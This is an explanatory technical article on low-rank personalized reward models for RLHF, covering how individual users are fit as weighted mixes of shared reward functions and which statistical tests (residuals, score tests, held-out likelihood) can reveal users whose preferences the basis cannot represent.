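# Detecting users whose preferences a low-rank reward model cannot represent

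## How a low-rank model represents a user, and what lies outside it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The developers then train or steer a large language model toward responses that score well.

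Developers commonly fit one reward function to all users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy. Giving the two responses in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

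Training a separate reward model from scratch for each user typically takes thousands of answers per user, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and hardly any user will give that many. A low-rank reward model is a compromise. Its developers learn a handful of shared reward functions from many people's answers and describe each user as a weighted mix of them. A new user then needs only a few weights, which can be estimated from a few dozen answers or fewer.

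Some users' preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted mix of the model's shared reward functions. The fitting procedure assigns these users weights anyway, and the weights look ordinary. Detecting these users therefore requires other evidence, such as how badly the model predicts their answers.

### From comparisons to rewards

The data consist of comparisons: in each one, a user sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links such answers to rewards. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

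P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking of responses the same but makes the predicted answers more consistent.

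Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *PAL* that the model assumes a single true ranking and treats all disagreement as noise. This objection is serious when the answers come from a crowd but much less so when they come from one person, because the noise is then only that person's own inconsistency.

Developers fit a reward function by choosing the one that gives the observed answers the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimizing the log loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each observed answer. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.693, so anything higher is worse than guessing. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives 95% to a response the user rejects has a loss of about 3 on that comparison.

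A reward function also needs something numerical to work on. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take a pretrained reward model, stop training it, and use it to turn each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers. This is the frozen embedding e(x, y). They then learn a matrix that converts the 4,096 numbers into K numbers, φ(x, y), each of which is the score from one base reward function. The K functions together are the basis. The reward for user u is

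r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y),

where w_u holds the user's K weights. In a comparison only the difference vector Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) counts, and the probability that the user prefers y₁ is σ(w_u · Δ).

K is deliberately small, because each added base function describes people in more detail but also adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers. Bose and colleagues try values from 2 to 50 and keep the one that predicts best on validation data. Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of feedback from about 1,500 people around the world, with synthetic judgments added. With 40 answers per user, they found little gain beyond six base functions. A small basis tends to leave out whatever only a few training users cared about.

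### Fitting the weights of a new user

To fit an unseen user, one whose comparisons were not used to learn the basis, the developer holds φ fixed and finds the K weights that minimize the log loss on that user's comparisons. Three groups published this idea at about the same time, as the reward-feature model (Barreto and colleagues), LoRe, and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues). Barreto and colleagues state that all three have the same architecture.

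The versions differ in the weights they permit. Barreto and colleagues let each weight be any real number, so a user can like or dislike a criterion, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, also allows either sign but penalizes the squared size of the weights to keep them from becoming extreme. LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one (the probability simplex). PAL has the same requirement, but its weights mix prototype users instead of reward functions.

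With the basis fixed, the log loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. PReF's developers rightly count this as a strength, since it makes the fit fast and reliable with little data. But only the search is reliable in this sense. With PReF's penalty, any set of answers has exactly one best weight vector, even answers chosen by coin toss.

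### Three users

Suppose, for example, that the two responses in every comparison differ in concision, formality and citing sources. Each difference is +1 if the first response has more of the quality and −1 if the second does, and all eight combinations are equally common. The basis has two functions, one for concision and one for formality, so neither responds to differences in citing sources.

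User A has true weights (2, 1, 0) and cares most about concision, somewhat about formality, and not at all about sources. User B has true weights (0, 0, 2) and cares only whether the response cites its sources. User C answers at random. The fits below assume unlimited comparisons from each user.

| User | Log loss of a correct model | Weights of either sign: fit and log loss | LoRe's constraint: fit and log loss |
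|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | (2, 1), 0.387 | (1, 0), 0.471 |
| B | 0.365 | (0, 0), 0.693 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.753 |
| C | 0.693 | (0, 0), 0.693 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.753 |

If weights can have either sign, the model recovers A exactly. For B, neither concision nor formality helps to predict the answers, because citations vary independently of both. Any nonzero weight would make the model more confident in guesses that are wrong half the time, so B's best weights are (0, 0), and the log loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. User C gets the same weights and log loss, but because C's answers have no pattern to predict, no model could do better. B is the most predictable person in the table, and a model that included citations as a feature would reduce B's log loss to 0.365.

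LoRe requires the weights to sum to one, so the fit can't use (0, 0) and has to favor at least one attribute. Equal weights do the least harm. In half of the comparisons, one response is both more concise and more formal, and the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, though B and C each prefer it only half the time. In the other half, the two attributes cancel and the model predicts 50%. The average log loss is 0.753, which is worse than guessing.

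In practice, B's fitted weights would not be exactly zero. With 20 comparisons, each would scatter around zero by about 0.45, so a result like (0.4, −0.5) would not be unusual. Someone with a mild taste for short, informal answers could have the same profile.

B's fit can look even more convincing when formality and citations are correlated. Suppose the more formal response also has more sources in three out of four comparisons. Formality then acts as a proxy for citations, and the fit with signed weights gives B (0, 0.80) and a log loss of 0.619. That is better than guessing and looks like a moderate preference for formality, but B has no such preference and will reject the formal response whenever the informal one has more sources.

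This matters because an application that uses the reward to choose among candidate responses will choose for B just as readily as for A. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), it will steer B toward short, formal responses, and whether those cite anything will be left to chance. The model returns an output for every user, and none of its outputs indicates that a user doesn't fit.

### What the permitted weights leave out

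Each user is a point in a space whose axes are the three qualities. The reward span, the set of all weighted sums of the base functions, is the plane of concision and formality. A lies in that plane. B lies two units above it, directly over the origin, and C, who has no stable preference, is at the origin. A fit with signed weights moves each user to the nearest point of the plane, so it places B at the origin, the same point as C.

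With two base functions, LoRe permits only the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the plane. The middle of that segment is the closest point to both B and C, and one end is the closest point to A. Ordinary distance works here because the three differences are uncorrelated and equally large. In general, one would measure the gap between a user's true reward differences and the closest permitted ones, averaged over the comparisons the user sees.

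Misfit is the part of a user's stable preferences that no permitted weights can reproduce. "Stable" excludes noise, such as C's coin tosses. The definition concerns reward functions rather than weights because the weights are not uniquely determined. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unconstrained weights, a developer can multiply the basis by any invertible K × K matrix and every user's weights by the inverse without changing any predictions. The span stays the same, but the individual weights can become almost anything. Odd weights therefore can't identify a badly represented user, and the example gives its base functions names like "concision" only for convenience.

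A user can fall outside the permitted set in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

#### Inside the span, outside the permitted weights

User A is in this position under LoRe's constraint. Both of A's preferences are in the basis, but the weights (2, 1) sum to three. The closest the model can get is (1, 0), which gives formality no weight. The error comes from the scale of A's weights. A answers more consistently than the constraint lets the model predict, so the fit puts all the weight on the stronger preference.

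If both base functions were three times as large, the weights (2/3, 1/3) would describe A perfectly. B and C would still have weights (0.5, 0.5), but the model would be far more confident in its predictions for them, and their log loss would rise to 1.121. Bose and colleagues learn the size of the base functions along with the rest of the model, so the scale suits the training users as a group, but the constraint still limits how far individuals can differ in scale.

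Simplex weights can also fail to represent dislikes. Consider someone who wants long answers and cares about nothing else, with true weights (−2, 0, 0). Signed weights represent this person exactly, with a log loss of 0.365. Simplex weights in the original basis cannot represent an aversion to concision. The best fit puts all the weight on formality, (0, 1), which this person is indifferent to, and has a log loss of 0.813.

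Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of LoRe's non-negative weights on 60 synthetic users with opposed tastes. With a single base function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out comparisons correctly, which is chance, because every user's reward was a positive multiple of the same function. Allowing signed weights on one function raised accuracy to 89%, and LoRe needed a second function to match that. This is expected because two opposite functions with non-negative weights can represent the same rewards as one function with signed weights. A LoRe basis with enough functions may well contain such opposed pairs, in which case the constraint reduces accuracy much less than in this example. A developer would have to check whether a given basis contains them.

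#### Outside the span, inside the embedding

User B belongs in this category if the frozen embedding encodes whether a response cites sources. Some linear function of the embedding's 4,096 numbers would then predict B's preferences well, but that function lies outside the span of the basis. In a LoRe model the span has at most 50 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the embedding, so many linear functions of the embedding lie outside it.

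A user's preferences can lie outside the model because K is too small or because of the choice of training users. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies when the shared part of the standard factorization can be learned efficiently. The training users' weights must together span every reward direction that could change which response is best. A simple greedy method then loses only a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. If the weights don't span these directions, the loss grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class.

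Kang assumes that the factorization holds for every user in a fixed set, so his theorem does not directly cover a misfit newcomer, but it does suggest how one can arise. If no training user cares about sources, no comparison gives the developer a reason to learn a function for them. A subtler failure occurs when every training user who values sources also values formality in the same proportion. The basis can then contain a single function for the sum of the two, which only half represents B, who wants one without the other.

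The restriction to directions that could change the best response is also useful because it excludes misfit too small to matter. In the example, a user with true weights (2, 1, 0.1) has some misfit, but the neglected 0.1 never reverses a preference.

#### Outside the embedding

Some preferences are not a linear function of the frozen embedding. The pretrained model may have discarded the relevant detail, or the preference may depend on a combination of features. For example, someone may want sources in long answers but dislike them in short ones. If the embedding records length and citations separately but not their combination, no weighted sum of its numbers can represent that preference. Adding new linear base functions would not help this person. The developer would have to change the embedding or add a nonlinear function on top of it.

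Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without identifying which rater had given which answer, then adapted only its last layer to each of 500 new synthetic users, using ten comparisons per user. The adapted model did no better than the unadapted one, whereas their own model, which learned its features from data that identified the raters, was correct about 70% of the time. They conclude that features learned without regard to the user do not capture how users differ. If they are right, embeddings taken from ordinary reward models would be poorly suited to representing those differences. But the experiment does not rule out that ten comparisons were too few to fit the last layer, which has far more inputs than the 32 features of their own model.

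The distinction between a gap in the basis and a gap in the embedding is clearest in LoRe as Bose and colleagues test it, because the embedding never changes. In PReF and the reward-feature model, developers also train the network beneath the base functions and freeze it only when new users arrive, so the training users partly determine what the final embedding contains.

#### Inside the span, but rare

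A low-rank reward model can perfectly fit a user who is unlike anyone in the training data. Suppose all the training users like both concision and formality, in varying proportions, and a new user dislikes both. If weights can be negative, the model can represent the new user exactly, because the span of the base functions includes their negative multiples.

Barreto and colleagues claim that their model can adapt to people whose preferences the training data do not reflect. Their synthetic users each like or dislike 13 fixed features of a response, which allows 8,192 different users. A held-out user usually has a new combination of likes and dislikes, but the training raters judged responses by the same 13 features. The experiment therefore shows that the model can adapt to new combinations of known criteria, but it does not test users who judge by a feature outside the 13.

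With few answers, a rare user may still get poor predictions. A penalty on large weights pulls the estimate toward zero, and the true weights of someone with strong and unusual tastes are farther from zero than most people's. After a handful of comparisons, such a person can look much like B. Further comparisons bring the rare user's estimated weights closer to the truth, while B's settle more firmly on (0, 0).

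## Residual error after projecting a user's comparisons onto the basis

With numerical ratings, a developer can detect misfit by finding the best weights for a user and measuring how much error is left. With yes/no answers, the total error of an ordinary fit contains almost no information about misfit, so the developer has to test whether the individual errors follow a pattern that the basis leaves out.

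### The ideal case: numerical ratings

Suppose users could state reward differences as numbers. User B would rate the response with more sources 2 points above the other, regardless of length or tone. One user's ratings of all N possible comparisons form a vector v. The vectors that some choice of weights can produce form a K-dimensional subspace S. A user without noise fits the model if and only if v lies in S.

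Deciding whether a signal lies in a known subspace is a standard problem in radar, communications and medical imaging, where engineers call it matched subspace detection. The classical methods assume that every entry of v is available, but no user rates every comparison. Balzano, Recht and Nowak (2010), in *High-Dimensional Matched Subspace Detection When Data are Missing*, worked out what to do with only n of the N entries. Their method keeps the rows of the basis that belong to rated comparisons, fits the weights by least squares on those rows, and takes the remaining squared error as the test statistic:

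R_obs = min over w of Σ (vᵢ − w · Δᵢ)², summed over the rated comparisons.

If v lies in S, some weights reproduce every rating and R_obs is zero, however many ratings are missing.

Entering 0 for every missing rating and projecting the whole vector onto S causes false alarms. Suppose user A rates three of the eight combinations of concision, formality and sources from the example, giving the differences (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) ratings of 3, 1 and −1. Least squares on these three ratings recovers the weights (2, 1) with no error. If the developer fills in the other five ratings with zeros, the weights come out as (0.625, 0.125) and the squared error on the three rated comparisons is 5.56, although the model represents A perfectly. If A's preferences were twice as strong, the error would be four times as large, so no fixed threshold would prevent the false alarm.

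With K ratings or fewer, the error is zero even for users the basis cannot represent, because K weights can reproduce any K numbers as long as the difference vectors are linearly independent. Suppose B rates the comparisons (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) as 2 and −2. The weights (0, 2) fit both exactly, so B looks like someone who cares only about formality. A third comparison drawn at random exposes the error half the time, when the more formal response has fewer sources. *Matched Topological Subspace Detector* (Liu, Tenorio and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a penalty that encodes prior knowledge about the weights when ratings are this scarce. The error is then no longer always zero, but whether it looks large depends on the prior.

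### How many ratings are enough

The number of ratings needed depends on how evenly the information is spread over the comparisons. Balzano and colleagues measure this with coherence:

μ(S) = (N/K) · max over j of ‖P_S eⱼ‖²,

where P_S is the projection onto S and eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Coherence is 1 when every comparison is equally informative about the weights, as in the example. It reaches its maximum of N/K when S contains one of the vectors eⱼ, meaning that some combination of the base functions affects a single comparison and no other. A random sample will probably miss that comparison.

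The coherence of y, the part of v outside S, is μ(y) = N · max yⱼ² / ‖y‖². For B it is 1. If B cared about sources only in medical questions, and these made up 1% of comparisons, the coherence would be 100, and most samples of a few dozen ratings would show no sign of the misfit.

Their Theorem 1 concerns ratings sampled uniformly with replacement. If

n ≥ (8/3) · K · μ(S) · ln(2K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

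[n(1 − α) − K μ(S)(1 + β)² / (1 − γ)] / N · R ≤ R_obs ≤ (1 + α)(n/N) · R,

where R = ‖v − P_S v‖² is the error over all N comparisons. The three correction terms, with α as it follows from the proof, are

- α = μ(y) · √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)
- β = √(2 μ(y) ln(1/δ))
- γ = √(8K μ(S) ln(2K/δ) / (3n)).

In words, the error on the rated comparisons is roughly the fraction n/N of the full error, minus what the K fitted weights absorb.

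For 8 base functions, coherence 1 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.0125 and the condition requires 153 ratings. The theorem isn't useful at 153 ratings, though, because γ is 0.999 and the subtracted term is so large that the lower bound is far below zero, which any squared error satisfies. The lower bound first becomes positive at 393 ratings, assuming y also has coherence 1.

In practice, far fewer ratings are enough. Balzano and colleagues ran simulations with N = 10,000 and a 50-dimensional subspace, drawing 100 different samples at each sample size n from a fixed vector entirely outside the subspace. For subspaces with low coherence, the error was positive in every run once n exceeded K μ(S) ln K. With 8 base functions and coherence 1, that threshold is 17 ratings instead of 393. For more coherent subspaces, the rule held often but not always. They describe their analysis as overly conservative,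 and 17 is the better guide for noiseless ratings.

Real ratings contain noise, so the error is positive for everyone and the developer needs a threshold. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². For a user who fits, the residual vector is (I − P) applied to the noise, where P projects the n ratings onto the K-dimensional space of fitted values. The matrix I − P has n − K eigenvalues equal to 1 and K equal to 0. The squared length of the residual vector, R_obs, divided by σ² is therefore a sum of n − K squared standard normal variables, so R_obs/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − K degrees of freedom.

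Balzano and colleagues give r degrees of freedom, where r is the dimension of the subspace (K here), but that is the count for the noise the fit absorbs. The remaining error has m − r degrees of freedom in their notation. Liu and colleagues use the same trace argument, but their formula starts from the total number of entries when it should start from the number observed. With 20 ratings and 8 base functions, the remaining error has 12 degrees of freedom, and the correct 5% threshold is 21.0. Using r instead gives 8 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 15.5, which would flag 21% of users whose preferences fit the basis perfectly.

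Setting the threshold also requires σ, the noise level in the user's ratings. A user who rates erratically has a large residual error even when the basis can represent their preferences, so the developer needs to estimate σ separately, for instance by repeating questions.

### Residuals for yes/no answers

A yes/no answer contains much less information than a rating. Let yᵢ be 1 if the user prefers the first response in comparison i and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ᵢ = σ(ŵ · Δᵢ) be the fitted model's probability that yᵢ = 1. The raw error, yᵢ − p̂ᵢ, is never zero, even for a perfect model, because yᵢ is either 0 or 1 and p̂ᵢ lies strictly between them.

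Statisticians rescale the raw error in two common ways. The Pearson residual is the raw error divided by its standard deviation under the model, √(p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)). The deviance residual is √(−2 ln qᵢ) with the sign of the raw error, where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the answer the user chose. If the model gives a response a 95% chance of being chosen and the user rejects it, the Pearson residual is −4.4 and the deviance residual is −2.4.

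The squared Pearson residuals sum to Pearson's statistic X², and the squared deviance residuals sum to the deviance, D, which equals 2n times the log loss on the fitted comparisons. Textbooks test both against a chi-square distribution. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, explain that these tests require many answers for each distinct set of inputs. With one answer per pair, the tests are invalid and can reject good models.

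For the deviance, the problem is worse than a wrong threshold. Write ηᵢ = ŵ · Δᵢ for the fitted reward gap. The deviance is

D = −2 Σ [yᵢηᵢ − ln(1 + e^ηᵢ)].

Replace yᵢ by p̂ᵢ + (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) and collect terms:

D = 2 Σ H(p̂ᵢ) − 2g, where g = Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)ηᵢ

and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. An unpenalized fit sets the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero, so Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)Δᵢ = 0. Taking the dot product with ŵ gives g = 0, and therefore

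D = 2 Σ H(p̂ᵢ).

The answers no longer appear on the right-hand side, so for given comparisons they affect the deviance only through the fitted weights. Two users with the same fitted weights on the same comparisons therefore have the same deviance, however well the model describes each of them. Tygert and Ward (2013), in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression*, give an equivalent formula, credit it to McCullagh and Nelder's 1989 textbook among others, and warn against using the deviance to judge fit.

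This is why A's log loss in the example equals the average entropy of A's predicted answers, and why B and C, who have the same weights, also have the same log loss. Suppose B answers one comparison of each of the eight kinds and always picks the response with more sources. C answers the same comparisons by tossing a coin, and the tosses happen to balance across concision and formality. Both users' fitted weights are (0, 0), and both deviances are 11.09. X² doesn't distinguish B from C either, because every prediction is 50%, which makes every squared Pearson residual 1 and X² 8 for both.

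A low deviance does not show that the basis can represent the user, either. With K or fewer linearly independent comparisons, some weights predict every answer correctly, and scaling them up drives the deviance toward zero. Such perfect fits remain common above K comparisons. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that with 8 base functions and 16 comparisons in general position, exactly half of all possible answer patterns can be fit perfectly, so a user who answered by tossing a coin would have an even chance of a perfect fit.

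### Other standard tests of fit

Many popular alternatives check calibration, which means whether events with a predicted probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the usual choice in medicine, sorts cases by predicted probability, divides them into ten groups and compares expected with observed counts. Calibration tests don't detect the problem with B, because the signed fit predicts 50% for every comparison and B prefers the first response half the time. The fit is perfectly calibrated even though it can't predict which response B will prefer.

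Tygert and Ward make the same point with real data. On a classic set of 39 observations with two explanatory variables, they tested a model that used neither variable. The deviance gave a P-value of 0.25, Pearson's statistic 0.39, and versions of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test about 0.6. When they sorted the errors using both omitted variables and looked for long runs of the same sign, the P-value fell to 0.0000003. An ordering fitted to the same answers will make any variable look more informative than it is, so the simulations behind such a P-value have to refit the ordering each time. Whatever the exact figure, a test for user B has to use information that the fitted model leaves out.

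A test of the Bradley-Terry model can miss a user whose rewards the basis cannot represent. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) tests whether any set of item scores could have produced a collection of comparisons. With k answers for each pair of M items, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Mk). The paper's test could detect someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. But B passes even though the basis is wrong for B, because B's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores that depend only on sources.

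### Repeated pairs, penalties and constraints

The deviance result assumed one answer per pair and an unpenalized fit, and each departure from these assumptions has a different effect.

If the user answers each pair many times, the developer can compare the observed share of choices on each pair with the predicted share. The chi-square reference then becomes approximately valid, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus K. Suppose B answers eight pairs, one of each kind, ten times each. B picks the better-sourced response about nine times in ten where the model predicts five, and X² comes to about 50 against a 5% threshold of 12.6. The developer must group the answers by pair of texts. Grouping them by differences in concision and formality would mix pairs where the sources favor the first response with pairs where they favor the second, and the shares would average to 50%,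 as the model predicts. The check also takes 80 answers, and people who remember their earlier choice will repeat it, so the answers aren't independent.

A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², like PReF's, changes the gradient condition to Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)Δᵢ = λŵ. Then g = λ‖ŵ‖², and the deviance is 2 Σ H(p̂ᵢ) − 2λ‖ŵ‖², which still depends only on the weights. The penalty therefore doesn't turn the deviance into a test.

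Shrinking the weights does disturb other tests, because it pulls predictions too close to the average and leaves a systematic error. Ebrahim (2026), in *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, simulated data from correct logistic models and fitted them with this kind of penalty. Across six settings, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the correct model between 92% and 100% of the time. He then re-examined a glaucoma model with 62 measurements on 196 eyes, for which no unpenalized fit exists. After he corrected for shrinkage, the evidence of misfit was more than 1,000 times weaker. The predicted risks were in a sensible order but too close to the average, so the model needed rescaling rather than new variables. A developer who tests a penalized reward model without such a correction may well wrongly conclude that the model cannot represent ordinary users.

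The deviance is partly informative only under LoRe's simplex constraint. The term g is the slope of the log-likelihood as all the weights are scaled up together. An unpenalized fit makes g zero, but a fit whose weights must sum to one cannot adjust their overall scale, so g depends on the user's answers.

| User under LoRe's constraint | Log loss the model expects, from its own predictions | Actual log loss |
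|---|---|---|
| A | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| B | 0.638 | 0.753 |
| C | 0.638 | 0.753 |

The gap between the two columns shows that the scale is wrong for all three users, but we still can't tell B from C.

### Testing a direction outside the basis

Because the size of the errors is so uninformative, a developer has to look at their pattern. B's errors clearly depend on the number of sources. B tends to choose the first response more often than the model predicts when that response has more sources than the second, and less often when it has fewer.

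Suppose the developer suspects a particular direction in the frozen embedding. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two responses along this direction in comparison i. The developer could add dᵢ to the model with its own weight and refit, but a score test makes this unnecessary. It asks only whether the log-likelihood would start to rise if that weight moved away from zero. The slope at zero is

T = Σ dᵢ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ),

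which is large when the errors line up with the direction. With vᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), its variance for a user who fits the model is approximately

V = Σ vᵢdᵢ² − bᵀF⁻¹b, where b = Σ vᵢdᵢΔᵢ and F = Σ vᵢΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

The first term is the variance T would have if the weights were known. The second corrects for the developer having fitted the weights to the same answers, since fitting removes any error the base functions could explain. When the model is right, the z-score T/√V has roughly a standard normal distribution. If the direction lies in the reward span, T and V are both zero, so the test does not apply.

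For B and the sources direction, the fitted weights are close to (0, 0), every p̂ᵢ is close to 0.5, and every dᵢ is +1 or −1. B prefers the better-sourced response with probability 0.881, so T grows by 0.381 per comparison on average, while V grows by 0.25. The expected z-score is 0.381n / (0.5√n) = 0.762√n. At n = 16 it is about 3, which corresponds to B choosing the better-sourced response 14 times out of 16. Fitting the two weights lowers the z-score slightly. For C the expected z-score is zero at any n. The test therefore distinguishes B from C, which the deviance could not do.

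In the earlier example, formality is a proxy for sources and accounts for part of B's preference for them, but this makes B only slightly harder to detect. The remaining errors still correlate with the part of sources that formality doesn't predict. The expected z-score after n comparisons is 0.713√n, so B needs about 18 comparisons instead of 16 to reach a score of 3.

With a penalized fit, the developer should first regress dᵢ on the base reward differences, weighting each comparison by vᵢ, and use the remainder in T. Otherwise, a direction correlated with formality could look like misfit only because the penalty pulled the formality weight toward zero. Using the remainder protects against this because, to a first approximation, the errors left by shrinkage follow the base functions and cancel out. An unpenalized fit gives the same answer with or without this step.

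This test belongs to a broader family of tests that treat predictable residuals as evidence of misfit. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (Shah and Bühlmann, 2015) proposed checking for this by fitting a flexible regression to the residuals. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to logistic regression, with versions aimed at chosen groups of variables, interactions or nonlinear effects.

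Ebrahim compared a residual-prediction test with his corrected Hosmer-Lemeshow test on data with 400 observations and 100 variables, where the model omitted the square of one variable. The residual-prediction test detected a moderate omission 71% of the time and a larger one every time. His own test detected them only 5% to 9% of the time, little better than its false-alarm rate. He recommends the residual approach to anyone who suspects a specific variable.

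A score test detects only the effect the developer specifies. A user who likes sources in long answers but dislikes them in short ones may show no overall trend along the sources direction, so the developer would have to test the product of length and sources. If the embedding doesn't record sources, the developer has no sources direction to test.

### Searching for an unknown direction

Often the developer has no particular direction in mind, and 15 comparisons are too few to find one by computing the z-score in all 4,096 dimensions of a LoRe embedding and keeping the largest.

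The 15 difference vectors will almost certainly be linearly independent in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the developer can find a direction that produces any 15 values of dᵢ, including values that match the user's errors exactly. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest squared z-score over all directions is Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/vᵢ. This is Pearson's X², so an unrestricted search gives the same statistic that doesn't work with one answer per pair. When the fitted weights are (0, 0), X² equals n whatever the answers are, so the best direction has a z-score of √15 = 3.87 for both B and C. B's real preference scores only about 2.95, so the search would return a spurious direction instead.

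Testing only the 4,096 coordinates, and not their combinations, still requires a much stricter threshold. If all of them were uncorrelated with the basis and with each other, about 11 would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

| Directions tested | z-score required | Comparisons until B's expected score reaches it |
|---|---|---|
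| 1 | 1.96 | 7 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 16 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 4.37 | 33 |

At the expected score, the test succeeds only about half the time, so reliable detection takes somewhat more comparisons than the table lists. The last row also assumes that B's preference matches one coordinate of the embedding, which is unlikely. With 15 comparisons and fitted weights near zero, no coordinate could pass, because the threshold of 4.37 is above the maximum possible score of 3.87.

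#### Named concepts

Based on the table, the most practical remedy seems to be a short list of named concepts, drawn up before looking at the user's answers. It might include sources, hedging, humor and use of examples. For each concept, the developer can embed pairs of responses that differ mainly in that quality and average the differences to get a direction. Going from 20 concepts to 100 requires only about five more comparisons, so the developer can err on the side of including a concept. This method misses any preference that is not on the list, unless it correlates with one that is.

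#### A penalty on the other directions

A developer can include every direction outside the basis, instead of choosing some, and penalize their weights heavily. This amounts to assuming that the weights are small and random, and testing whether their variance is above zero. For each pair of comparisons, the test statistic multiplies the two errors by each other and by the similarity of the comparisons' difference vectors outside the basis, then adds up the products. This sum is large when similar comparisons have similar errors. The related le Cessie-van Houwelingen test, one of five that Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend after a large simulation study, averages the errors of neighboring cases.

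This produces a single test with no search, but it spreads its power over every direction. If the 4,096 directions were uncorrelated and equally large, B would need roughly 470 comparisons for the statistic to lie three standard deviations above its chance level. With only 20 directions, B would need about 33, still twice as many as testing the 20 separately would require. The penalty helps most when it is lighter on directions that are likely to matter, such as those along which responses vary most, but choosing them again requires prior knowledge.

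#### Pooling over users

If other people share the missing preference, their answers can reveal the direction even when each person answers only a few comparisons. Suppose 1,000 users answer 15 comparisons each, and 100 of them care about sources as B does. The squared z-scores along the sources direction would add up to about 1,800, whereas chance alone would give 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 45. This difference is far larger than a search over 4,096 coordinates requires. The developer squares the scores before adding them because otherwise the scores of people who like sources and people who dislike them would cancel.

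A pooled result shows that the basis lacks a direction many users need, and the same residuals can help build a new base function. It doesn't identify which users need that direction, but the developer can then test each unseen user along that direction alone, which moves B from the last row of the table to the first. Pooling doesn't help with a user whose taste no one else shares.

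## Held-out likelihood and comparison with other models of the same user

The deviance is a weak measure of misfit because it is computed on the same answers used to fit the weights. To avoid this problem, the developer sets aside some of the user's comparisons, fits the weights on the rest, and computes the log loss and accuracy on the held-out comparisons.

A held-out score still doesn't measure misfit by itself, since it is also 0.693 for both B and C. To find out whether another model could predict their new answers, the developer has to score other models on the same held-out comparisons.

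### Splitting by prompt or conversation

Users often judge several responses to the same prompt, in which case splitting the comparisons at random into fitting and held-out sets leaks information between them. Suppose a user ranks three responses x, y and z in that order, and the comparisons of x with y and of y with z are used for fitting while the comparison of x with z is held out. The held-out difference vector is the sum of the other two, so any linear reward model that gets both fitted comparisons right must also get the held-out one right, even if the user ranked the responses at random.

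Eldagla and colleagues point out that splitting the data by pair lets a trained model memorize which response wins, while an untrained baseline gains nothing. This leak helps flexible models most, so the developer could see misfit where there is none. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts, with all their responses, in their synthetic data, and whole conversation turns in real data. Holding out entire conversations is safer still, since later turns usually build on earlier ones.

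Splitting by prompt doesn't remove an artifact that is present in every comparison. Eldagla and colleagues found that the preprocessing in LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% when they fixed the formatting. An accuracy of 98% is suspicious anyway, because even B, who is very consistent, gives the less likely answer 12% of the time.

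### Models to compare with

The table gives the long-run held-out log loss of five models in the running example. The population model has weights (1, 1) for concision and formality, and the "other user" has weights (1, 2). The richer model adds a weight for sources.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Population model | 0.457 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Another user's weights | 0.618 | 1.181 | 1.181 |
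| The user's own weights | 0.387 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Richer model | 0.387 | 0.365 | 0.693 |

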